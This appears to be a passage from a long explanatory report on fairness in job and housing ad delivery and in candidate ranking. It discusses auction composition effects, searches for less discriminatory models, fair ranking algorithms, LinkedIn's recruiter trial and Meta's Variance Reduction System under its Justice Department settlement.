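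The limit has to allow for chance as well. If each impression were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, about 8% of ads with 300 impressions would miss an even split by more than 5 percentage points. With 1,000 impressions, fewer than 0.2% would. The settlement sets separate targets for ads with more than 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000.

The state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google chose the state's population, which is half women, as its baseline because it wanted to avoid widening the gender gap in business ownership. Women owned only 39% of US businesses in 2023, so an audience that was 61% men would have matched a baseline of existing owners. The agency could not have made this choice with VRS, because advertisers can't change its baseline, which is the platform's eligible users.

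The case for deciding in advance rests mainly on this kind of reasoning. Deciding in advance prevents a company from changing its target later, but it doesn't ensure that the original target was right.

### Test the whole system

Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022), in *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, set out nine principles for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. One is that organisations should be responsible for entire systems as deployed, not only for their parts. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) support this principle in *Fairness Under Composition* by proving that advertisers who each behave fairly can produce an unfair result when they compete for the same users.

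Suppose Anna and Ben are equally qualified for a job. The employer treats them alike and bids to show each of them its ad 80% of the time. A household goods shop bids for Anna 70% of the time, because she has just moved house, and for Ben 20% of the time. That is fair too, since they differ in their need for furniture. There is room for one ad, and the shop wins whenever both bid. Each person's chance of seeing the job ad is then:

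**P(job ad) = (1 − chance that the shop bids) × chance that the employer bids**

This gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% for Anna and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% for Ben. If shops generally bid more for women, the same calculation produces a gap between the sexes, which is how Lambrecht and Tucker explain the science careers ad. The theorem also holds when the shop doesn't always win. Any rule for choosing between the two ads will produce an unfair result for some pair of fair advertisers, though not for every pair.

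Dwork and Ilvento also offer a remedy, which is to choose the advertiser at random first and only then let that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. With a coin toss, the figures become:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the job ad, shop wins ties | 24% | 64% |
| Sees the job ad, coin toss first | 40% | 40% |
| Sees no ad, shop wins ties | 6% | 16% |
| Sees no ad, coin toss first | 25% | 50% |

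Anna and Ben now have the same chance of seeing the job ad, but the space is empty far more often, so a platform would lose money. Offering the empty space to the other advertiser would make Anna's chance fall below Ben's again.

Checking only the overall result can also mislead. In another of their examples, an employer notices that its ad reaches too few women and bids more for them. Household goods companies still outbid it for new mothers, so the extra ads go to other women. Men and women now see the ad equally often, but new mothers still rarely see it. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would reveal this.

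A similar problem can arise when a recruiter assesses each applicant fairly but stops once the shortlist is full, because people with friends at the company hear about the job first and apply early. If all the applications have arrived, the recruiter can solve this by shuffling them before reading them. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no method can guarantee fairness if applications arrive one by one in an unfavourable order and the recruiter doesn't know how many to expect.

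The theorem shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Sapiezynski and colleagues tested a real platform by sending two job ads to the same Special Ad audience, built from a random list of Americans. The people shown the ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, while those shown the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men. Even a well-balanced targeting tool would not have prevented this skew, because it arose in delivery.

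### Search for less discriminatory alternatives

Two equally accurate models can treat groups very differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, half of each group would repay, and two models each judge 80% of the applicants correctly. The first model wrongly rejects 20 women and wrongly accepts 20 men, so it approves 30% of women and 70% of men. The second wrongly rejects ten people and wrongly accepts ten in each group, so it approves 50% of both.

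Black and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models. Developers already try many versions of a model to improve accuracy, changing the input data, the settings or the way they fill in missing values. They could also compare the gap between groups in each version and, among those that perform about equally well, keep the one with the smallest gap. A hiring site could do this with its relevance models by comparing how much exposure each gives to men and women.

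Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a basic search for less discriminatory models on two public datasets. They trained up to 100 versions of a model on slightly different samples, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups, and checked that model on new data. On an income dataset, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model, 1.7 for a second and 1.0 for a third. By the researchers' measure, the third type also became slightly more useful and the second slightly less. On a much smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search made no significant difference.

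An independent monitor found that the online lender Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants. The monitor then tried different settings and combinations of the model's inputs, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps whose performance was within the margin of uncertainty of the original. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The process took almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

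Companies object that such a search could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But they also show that a company with full information about the population could efficiently find one that is almost as good. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for when to stop, based on this product:

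**Expected gain from one more model = chance that it beats the best so far × average improvement if it does**

The more models a company has trained, the less likely another one is to improve on the best so far. By their formula, after 100 models the company can be 95% confident that this chance is at most about 7%. If the best model so far has a gap of 5 points, the improvement can't exceed 5 points, so one more model would reduce the gap by less than 0.4 points on average. The company can stop once the expected reduction is too small to justify the cost of training another model. In tests on public data, including mortgage records, the actual gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

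It can also be too easy to find an alternative that only looks better. A rule could select exactly the people who repaid in a lender's old records, and everyone in its recent ones. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no gap between groups on the recent ones, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, and be wary if it is much more complex than the original model. Claimants must also look for alternatives with limited resources and little information about the model they are challenging, a problem that *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) addresses.

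These searches also keep the model's purpose fixed. For a job ad, predicting applications from qualified people instead of clicks might matter more than repeatedly retraining the click model. The better alternative may also be outside the model. For example, Imana and colleagues divided an ad's budget between groups, which reduced skew at a lower cost than VRS.

### Involve the people affected and keep records for outsiders

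Batya Friedman, who co-wrote the 1996 paper on bias in computer systems, later developed value-sensitive design with other researchers. Designers using this method identify everyone a system affects, including people who never use it, and study what matters to them before settling the technical details. For a job ad, that would include the women who never see it. If job seekers said they would rather see ten vacancies once than one vacancy ten times, the designers would have a reason to measure reach instead of impressions. Corpus and Koenecke note that an advertiser could also base its target audience on the preferences of the local community.

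The ACM principles focus on documentation and outside scrutiny. Baeza-Yates and Matthews want developers to document how they chose their data and models and how they looked for bias. They also want companies to make outside testing easier, for example by dropping terms of service that discourage researchers from publishing results. In their view, trade secrets and privacy can justify giving access only to qualified people, but not preventing outside scrutiny. Facebook's decision to disable the New York University researchers' accounts seems to conflict with this principle.

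However, if a company documents every model it rejected, a claimant may later point to one with a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues found that this can happen even to a company acting in good faith. With one type of model, the version that looked least discriminatory during development remained so on new data only 37% of the time. They warn against punishing companies merely for considering and rejecting a model that later turns out to be better, since companies might then stop looking for less discriminatory models.

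The engineering association IEEE (2025) published a more detailed standard, IEEE 7003-2024, in January 2025. It covers how to choose data for checking bias, how to state the limits within which a system has been validated, and how to keep users from misreading the system's results. The standard centres on a "bias profile", which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as a record of decisions about identifying bias, assessing risks and reducing them throughout a system's life. An ad platform's profile might record why it chose the eligible audience as its baseline and who approved the permitted gap.

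A company could complete every step of the process these documents prescribe and still deliver job ads mostly to men. When the ACM issued an earlier set of principles in 2017, Stuart Shapiro, the chair of its US policy council, said that following them "cannot guarantee that there will be no biased algorithms", according to ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias*. The benefit of outside audits is clearer, because they have uncovered much of the known bias in ad delivery.

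A newer European standard, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The November 2026 version, listed in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sets out requirements for assessing and treating bias under the EU's AI Act, including bias that comes from design choices as well as data. *Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies can feasibly and legitimately do this work, given that it involves fundamental rights.

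## Can a ranking be made fairer, and at what cost?

A hiring site that ranks too few women near the top can intervene at three points. It can change the training data, for example by correcting labels that reflect past recruiters' preference for men. It can change the learning objective, so that the model minimises prediction errors plus a penalty for any gap in exposure between men and women. Or it can rearrange the finished list without changing the model.

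LinkedIn rearranged the finished list in its search tool for recruiters. Geyik and colleagues, who built the system, give two reasons in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. Rearranging the finished list works with any model, so engineers can keep using the method when they replace the model. The site also removes some candidates after scoring them, such as people who already work for the recruiter's company, which could upset a balance achieved earlier.

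Rearranging has drawbacks too. The site must know or infer each candidate's sex when it builds the list, and the scores stay as biased as they were. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes how LinkedIn later approached bias in the models themselves. The company's engineers look for the cause first, then try remedies that need no demographic data, such as more balanced training data, and use demographic data only as a last resort.

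### A minimum at every position

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, repair a finished list by requiring a minimum number of protected candidates at every position. The user of the algorithm chooses a target share for the protected group and a significance level, which controls how large a shortfall the algorithm tolerates. It then works as follows:

1. It sorts the protected candidates by score in one queue and everyone else in another.
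2. For each position, it calculates how many protected candidates the list must contain by that point.
3. It fills the list from the top. If the list would otherwise fall below the minimum, it takes the best remaining protected candidate. If not, it takes the best remaining candidate from either queue.

The minimum comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Suppose the target share is 50% women and the significance level is 10%. Filling the first seven places is then like tossing a fair coin seven times, which has 128 possible results. One result contains no women and seven contain exactly one, so the chance of at most one woman is 8/128, or 6%. That is below 10%, so one woman is too few. The chance of at most two is 29/128, or 23%, so two are enough.

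The table shows the minimums for the first ten places, and the list that results if every man scores higher than every woman.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of women so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Candidate | Man | Man | Man | Woman | Man | Man | Woman | Man | Woman | Man |

The rule is lenient enough to leave the six applicants from the earlier example in their original order.

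Testing every position makes it more likely that a fair list will be rejected. Each test has at most a 10% chance of rejecting a list made by fair coin tosses, but the list has to pass every test, so with the minimums in the table it has a 13% chance of failing somewhere in the first ten places. Lowering the threshold for each test to 6% moves the first required woman from fourth place to fifth and cuts the chance of failure to 7.5%. Longer lists need a stricter threshold, which Zehlike and colleagues calculate as about 2% for a list of 100 and 1% for a list of 1,000. A standard correction for independent tests would be too strict, because a list that is short of women at seventh place is probably short at eighth as well.

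They tried the algorithm on several sets of real scores, and the table shows three of the results. "Quality kept" compares the scores in the new list with those in the original, giving more weight to higher places. The last column shows how far the person with the strongest complaint, who was ranked below somebody with a much lower score, fell in the list.

| List | Protected group | Share before | Share after | Quality kept | Places lost |
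|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,500 by US college admission test | Women | 49% | 57% | 99.96% | 365 |
| Top 100 by German credit rating | People under 35 | 24% | 50% | 99.1% | 30 |
| Top 1,000 by low predicted risk of reoffending | African Americans | 25% | 46% | 98.6% | 319 |

The user of the list loses almost nothing on average, but a few of the people ranked on it can lose a great deal. How much a fall in rank matters depends on how close the scores are. The fall of 365 places on the admission test amounted to less than 2% of the range of scores, because so many applicants had nearly the same result, while the fall of 319 places in the list of offenders amounted to 20%.

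When candidates have the same score, a site can reorder them without lowering the ranking's quality. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (Nigam, Springael and Sörensen, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes a ranking with ties and finds the closest fair ranking, but tests it only on synthetic data.

### A lottery over rankings

A minimum number of women doesn't guarantee them a particular amount of attention. Singh and Joachims set exposure directly, and they do it by choosing probabilities instead of a single order. Let P(i, j) be the probability that applicant i appears in place j. The aim is to maximise the expected usefulness of the list to the employer:

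**Usefulness = Σ relevance of i × attention weight of j × P(i, j)**

Each applicant's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities for each place. The fairness rule, such as equal average exposure for men and women, is one more equation. The aim and the rules all use weighted sums of the probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. For six applicants it has 36 unknowns, whereas searching every possible order would mean checking 720.

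The solution is a table of probabilities, but an employer has to see a single list. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, any such table can be written as a weighted mixture of fixed orders, and six applicants never require more than 26 orders. The site draws one of these orders at random, using the weights as probabilities. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a recruiter who repeats a search gets the same list.

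If men and women must get equal exposure, one optimal solution for the six applicants uses only two orders, chosen between by coin toss. Both alternate between men and women, one starting with the best man and the other with the best woman. The usefulness of the list falls by 0.4%, from 2.647 to 2.636. If exposure must instead be proportional to relevance, a man comes first about 57% of the time and the loss is slightly smaller.

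The loss is small because the applicants are so similar. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would produce the same alternating lists, but the employer would lose about 21% of the usefulness. A site's operators therefore can't know how much equal exposure will reduce usefulness until they know how different the groups' scores are.

The lottery is fair only on average, so it does little for an applicant at the bottom of the only list an employer sees. Evening out attention over many searches has the same limitation.

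### When the scores are wrong

Both methods start from relevance scores, which may themselves be biased. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of Black pilots who get fewer chances to fly and therefore record fewer flight hours. An airline that ranks pilots by hours would treat the effect of that exclusion as a lack of merit.

A minimum share limits the damage when a model takes the same amount off every woman's score, which is a common error. The model still ranks the women correctly among themselves, so the minimum brings the best of them up the list. It doesn't help if the model undervalues some women more than others, for example those who took time off to raise children. The algorithm also can't detect whether the scores are biased. Zehlike and colleagues leave that judgement, and the choice of target, to whoever uses it.

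Scores can also be uncertain without being biased. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this with another linear programme and lottery. Suppose the evidence gives one applicant a 55% chance of being the best and another a 45% chance. An ordinary ranking would always put the first applicant on top. Under the strictest version of the paper's rule, each applicant's chance of being ranked first would match their chance of being the best, so the second would come first in 45% of the lists. A site can relax the rule to keep its rankings more useful. But it has to estimate those chances, and if prejudice has affected the estimates, the lottery will reproduce that prejudice.

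### LinkedIn's test on real recruiters

LinkedIn's rule is stricter than a statistical minimum. At every position, the number of women so far must equal their target share of the list, rounded either up or down. The algorithm picks the highest-scoring candidate who keeps the list within these limits. With a target of 50%, the first ten places must contain five women, compared with three in the earlier table. LinkedIn sets the target to the percentage of women among the people who match the recruiter's criteria.

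The company tested this for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw the rearranged lists and the rest saw the originals. The share of searches that met the standard for representation rose from 33% to 95%. The less well represented sex fell short of its target share of the first 100 results by roughly 23% on average in the original lists and about 1% in the new ones.

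Recruiters sent about as many messages to candidates as before, and candidates accepted about as many, with no significant change in either number. These results come from a large randomised trial on a working product, so they are strong evidence that making the ranking fairer did little harm to LinkedIn's customers. LinkedIn introduced the system for all recruiters worldwide.

The published results don't show whether women benefited. Geyik and colleagues report the total number of messages but not how many went to women or how many women got jobs. If recruiters had scrolled past the women the algorithm moved up and contacted the same men as before, the total would be the same.

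### Is this a quota?

In the alternating list, the first woman scored 0.79 but appears above a man who scored 0.81, because she is a woman. Anyone who thinks a system should treat people only as individuals will object. Zehlike and colleagues partly accept this description, since they present their algorithm as a tool for positive action, which means deliberately favouring a disadvantaged group.

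LinkedIn's choice of target partly answers the objection. Suppose 80 men and 20 women match a search, and the site shows them on five pages of 20. Rearranging puts four women on each page. The list still contains 20 women, and the recruiter still decides whom to contact. A hiring quota would fix the number of women who get jobs. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* that US employment law prohibits such quotas, so companies aim their diversity policies at the shortlist.

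But few recruiters read all five pages, so a man who drops from the first page to the second is less likely to be seen. Whether he has a fair complaint depends on what the scores measure. If they predict who will do the job well, he has lost his place to a weaker candidate. If women score lower because past recruiters overlooked them, he owed his original place partly to that bias. His complaint is stronger when the target exceeds the group's share of the qualified pool, such as when a company requires that women make up half the shortlist but they are far fewer than half of the qualified applicants.

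LinkedIn has since separated the two aims. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues write that its models must treat equally qualified people equally and must not include affirmative action. The company treats rearranging results as a product decision, which needs user research and closer oversight. It also has a milder option, a message that tells recruiters women are under-represented in their results and suggests broader search criteria. The separation makes it clearer who is responsible for each decision, but it doesn't settle the objection, because a candidate's final position is the same whichever team moved them.

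### When people choose from the list

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested whether a fairer list changes who gets chosen. In the study, 1,079 people recruited online acted as employers on an imitation of the errands site TaskRabbit. Each participant saw three lists of workers, one each for help with moving house, staffing an event and shopping. Each list showed ten real workers, seven men and three women, under invented names, and the participant chose four of them.

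The researchers randomly assigned each participant to TaskRabbit's ranking, a random order or an order produced by LinkedIn's algorithm. With a target of 42% women, the algorithm placed the three women second, fourth and sixth. The table shows women's share of the workers chosen.

| Job and choice | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
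| Moving, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staff, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staff, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair order greatly increased women's chance of being the first choice, which is the choice that matters to someone hiring one person. It increased their share of all four choices much less, and a random order achieved a good part of the same gain.

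The benefit also depended on the workers' records. In one set of ten workers, nobody had much experience and TaskRabbit had put the women last. The fair order raised women's share of the choices for moving jobs in that set from 12% to 22%. In another set, the men had completed many more tasks, and women's share rose only from 17% to 18%. In the third, the women had strong records and employers already chose them often. Their share of the choices for event staff was 49% under TaskRabbit's order and 47% under the fair one.

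Employers' own preferences also mattered. The researchers repeated the experiment with the sexes swapped, so three of the ten workers were men with the women's original records. Under the fair order, these men got 31% of the choices for moving jobs, compared with 28.5% for the women. For shopping and event staffing, the men did worse than the women had. Some participants explained that they chose against one sex for one job and made up for it in another.

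Sühr and colleagues describe their comparison of the three sets as exploratory. The participants earned less than a dollar each, made no real hires, and saw all ten workers on one page. On a real site, where people have to scroll, position may matter more and a fair order may have a larger effect.

The gains from a balanced shortlist can shrink even if employers have no preference for either sex. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for a job, the two groups are equally able, and an algorithm must shortlist ten of each. It takes the top seventh of the men and the top third of the women. If the manager hires five people using the same criteria as the algorithm, she will choose the same five she would have chosen from the full list of applicants. If her criteria are unrelated to the algorithm's, half of the people she hires will be women on average.

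Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated where real employers fall between these extremes. They used records of nearly 800,000 applications to eight US technology companies to train models that predict who passes the first screening and who passes the first interview. They then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs to which fewer women than men had applied. Women were 31% of the applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who passed the interview, so about half of the gain disappeared. For engineering and technical jobs, the final figure was 36%. The researchers suggest that technical skills are easier to read from a résumé, so screeners and managers agree about them more often.

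The researchers propose shortlisting on qualities that the manager's judgement doesn't cover. An algorithm could look for women whom managers tend to overlook but who would still be competitive by the managers' standards. In simulations, this increased women's share of hires without much loss of quality. No company has reported trying it, and the simulations depend on a model that predicted interview decisions only moderately well. Given one candidate who had passed and one who had not, the model scored the one who had passed higher 68% of the time.

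### Newer work on sellers and AI answers

Tu and colleagues let each seller put its own value on a view and a sale. Their algorithm, EquityRank, balances sellers' gains against the relevance of the results. In tests with simulated shoppers on several large sets of shopping and recommendation data, it balanced the two better than earlier methods did, but the sellers were not protected groups. A real site would also have to find out how much each seller values views and sales. Tu and colleagues suggest using what a seller will pay for exposure, but this could understate the needs of sellers with little money.

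Ranking also affects the answers of AI assistants, because many of them search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search doesn't retrieve a person's page, that person is unlikely to appear in the answer. Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, tested several ways of ranking the documents, using 4,800 Wikipedia articles about notable people, half of them women, in 48 fields. For each question, such as who would be a good role model in a field, the system gave five excerpts to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The last column of the table shows how often the people named in the answers had a correct citation.

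| How the system chose the five excerpts | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| About half from each sex | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| By lottery, adjusted towards equal exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Choosing about equal numbers of excerpts from women and men didn't equalise exposure, probably because the women's excerpts tended to come last. With the attention weights from the six-person example, women in the last two of five places get 28% of the exposure. The lottery corrected this, but women then received well over half of the citations, and many more answers contained citation errors.

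This evidence is weak because the study used one small model, 320 trials and excerpts of only 100 words. The loss may be larger or smaller in other systems. The study's finding that an answer largely reflects which documents the system retrieves is more plausible, and Tikoo reports that Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Neither result shows what would happen to living people who depend on an assistant's recommendation for work, such as the doctors in Gillani and Baig's experiment.

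## Can ad delivery be made fairer, and who pays for it?

A hiring site can move a woman up a list of job candidates at little cost, but showing an ad to more women can be expensive because the platform has to win auctions against other advertisers who want to reach them. The platform can raise the advertiser's bid, which uses up the advertiser's budget sooner, or it can give the ad a free advantage in the auction and lose money it could have earned from a rival ad.

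The main real-world test of fairer ad delivery is Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), which the company built under its 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department and launched for US housing ads in early 2023.

### The terms of the settlement

The Department of Justice had accused Meta of housing discrimination, both in the targeting tools it gave advertisers and in its own delivery of ads. Meta denied liability. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the company agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. It also agreed to change its delivery system, the first time it had done so in response to a civil rights lawsuit.

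The settlement compares two ratios for each ad. Imana and colleagues define the baseline, called the eligible ratio, as follows for a group g:

**Eligible ratio(g) = impressions of all ads among eligible people in g / impressions of all ads among all eligible people**

The count covers the previous 30 days. A person is eligible if they fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad on Meta's platforms in that time. The delivery ratio describes what happened to the ad itself:

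**Delivery ratio(g) = the ad's impressions among people in g / all the ad's impressions**

The settlement calls the distance between the two "variance", although this isn't the variance of statistics textbooks:

**Variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio(g) − delivery ratio(g) |**

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and Meta delivers 40% of an ad's impressions to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the share of impressions that Meta would have to move from women to men to match the baseline.

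Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users declare, and for race, which it estimates with BISG. The formula for race has four groups: white, Black, Hispanic and other. Because it adds up differences in shares, the variance can be low even when a small group loses most of its expected impressions. If Black users' eligible ratio is 12% and an ad delivers only 2% of its impressions to them, with the other 10 points going to white users, the variance is 10%. That is within the wider of the settlement's two limits, although Black users got a sixth of their baseline share.

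The limits are 10% and 5%. Meta must meet targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads within a limit over four months, so not every ad has to be within the limits. The targets rose in stages during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, alongside the results for two periods. The 2024 results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviews Meta's figures, and the earlier results come from Guidehouse's first report.

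| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, early 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but about one in seven of these ads in mid-2024 still missed the baseline for race by more than 10 percentage points. The table can't show how much VRS contributed to the result, because it compares coverage with the targets, not with delivery before VRS.

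Guidehouse tested Meta's calculations on 10,000 simulated ads and 10 million simulated users. For the larger ads, raising the BISG threshold from 50% to 60% slightly increased coverage for race at the 10% limit, from 78.5% to 80.8%. The test can reveal errors in Meta's calculations, but it can't show who saw a real ad.

### How VRS changes a bid

While an ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures its variance and adjusts the bid that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. In effect, it adds a multiplier to the auction formula:

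**Total value = bid × VRS multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

Suppose the earlier job ad that lost every auction for women is a housing ad instead. It is worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for a woman and 10 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35 for a man, and the best competing ad is worth 0.30. A multiplier of 1.5 for women raises the housing ad's value to 0.35, so women see it too. A multiplier of 0.75 for men lowers its value to 0.275, so men stop seeing it. Both changes can narrow the gap between the two groups, but only the first shows the ad to more women.

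Timmaraju and other Meta engineers described the system in a 2023 paper. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose actions that lead to good results. According to Imana and colleagues, the program learns from past data whether raising or lowering a bid is more likely to reduce variance, without being given the viewer's sex or race.

Meta adds random noise to the measurements so that nobody can use them to work out an individual's estimated race. The company acknowledges that this makes the measurements less precise. Imana and colleagues write that Meta hasn't disclosed the amount of noise, even to the reviewer, but Guidehouse reports that Meta's 2023 agreement with the department defines it.

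Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents VRS as a step towards more equitable delivery and cites Guidehouse's finding that the company had met its targets. It also announces plans to extend the system to employment and credit ads later that year. But the targets don't measure what the system costs advertisers, and Meta gives Guidehouse no information on costs.

### An independent test

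Imana and colleagues measured those costs by running two copies of each ad, one with VRS and one without. They used ads for things other than housing and labelled one copy of each as housing, which turned VRS on. They couldn't use real housing ads because advertisers have to declare them as housing, and Meta may reject any that aren't declared.

The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers expected the hair ad to be shown disproportionately to Black women and the golf ad to white men. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a $20 budget and clicks as the goal. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers tested each ad separately for race and sex, using three audiences per test, for a total of 36 pairs.

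They also needed the eligible ratio, which Meta doesn't reveal. They estimated it by averaging the delivery of all the ads with VRS, which gave 42% Black, 58% white, 45% male and 55% female. This estimate is partly circular because it assumes that VRS hits its target on average. But it closely matches the accounts Meta found for the voters on the lists, which were about 43% Black and 45% male.

By this estimate, all 18 ads in the race tests had a variance above 10% without VRS. With VRS, all 18 were below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. Variance by sex needed less correction, since 15 of 18 ads were already below 5% without VRS. The race results are good evidence that VRS does what the settlement requires, at least for ads labelled as housing.

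The ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. Both copies had the same budget, so the advertiser got less for its money, while Meta apparently gave up little or nothing on that ad.

In four of the hair ad's six pairs, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a corresponding rise in the other's. This is leveling down, because the gap shrank without making the people who had been missing out any more likely to see the ad.

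The two copies ran on separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but this means rival advertisers may have affected them differently. If the housing label changes anything besides VRS, the measured effect of VRS would include that too. Most of the 36 pairs showed lower reach and higher costs, so the overall result is more convincing than the result for any one pair or for the hair ad alone.

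VRS had much less effect on the kinds of ad that Meta had added voluntarily. Imana and colleagues ran the hair ad again on three audiences, this time labelled as employment or credit:

| Label on the hair ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None, so no VRS | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for the employment and credit versions stayed above 10%. The test used a single ad that wasn't for a job or a loan, so real job and loan ads might have different results. But the result suggests employers shouldn't assume VRS will correct a job ad as fully as the court-supervised version corrects a housing ad. Meta isn't legally required to meet the housing targets for the other categories, and Imana and colleagues call on it to publish the targets it does use.

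### What the targets allow

A company could meet the settlement's targets without giving many more people access to housing ads. Imana and colleagues identify three weaknesses that make this possible.

The settlement bases variance on impressions rather than on the number of people who see an ad. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex has half of the impressions. If the baseline is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women saw the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend calculating variance from reach, which counts each person once.

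**The coverage figures give every ad equal weight**, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Since 19% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could in principle exempt the largest 19%. The researchers estimated the effect using 32,867 US political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. Exempting the largest 19% of ads would exempt 79% of impressions, compared with 19% if the ads were chosen at random.

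This calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do, and it isn't evidence that Meta favours small ads. Larger ads did slightly better in Guidehouse's figures. In mid-2024, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within the 10% limit for race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. But the first group includes every ad above 1,000 impressions, so the very largest campaigns could still have done poorly. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

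**Meta can reduce variance by showing an ad to fewer people.** Suppose an ad has 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, and the baseline is an even split. Its variance is 10%. If Meta cuts the men's impressions to 400, the variance falls to zero, but women's impressions don't increase. A rule against reducing the total would prevent this, because an even split of 1,000 impressions would give women 500.

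The nonprofit Upturn published minimum standards based on this research. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that VRS covers only race and sex, so it doesn't address skew by disability, for example. It also doesn't check combinations of traits. If half of an ad's impressions went to Black men and half to white women, the ad could pass the race and sex tests without any Black women seeing it.

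Ebadolahi also argues that a fairness target should not depend on past delivery. The eligible ratio depends on it because it counts the ads Meta has recently shown to each group. If the auctions have been delivering fewer ads of every kind to women, the baseline for women will be lower too.

### Who bears the cost?

Some loss of reach is hard to avoid if one group costs more to reach. Suppose a landlord has $20 to spend on an ad that costs 1 cent to show to a man and 1.5 cents to show to a woman, and nobody sees it twice. The table shows four possible results.

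| Delivery | Men reached | Women reached | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 1,400 | 400 | 1,800 | $20.00 |
| Equal numbers, same budget | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | $20.00 |
| Equal numbers, same total | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | $22.50 |
| Equal budgets | 1,000 | 667 | 1,667 | $20.00 |

If the ad reaches equal numbers of women and men on the same budget, 400 more women see it and 600 fewer men do. Women gain, so this isn't leveling down, but the landlord reaches 11% fewer people. Keeping the total at 1,800 would cost another $2.50, which either the landlord or the platform would have to pay.

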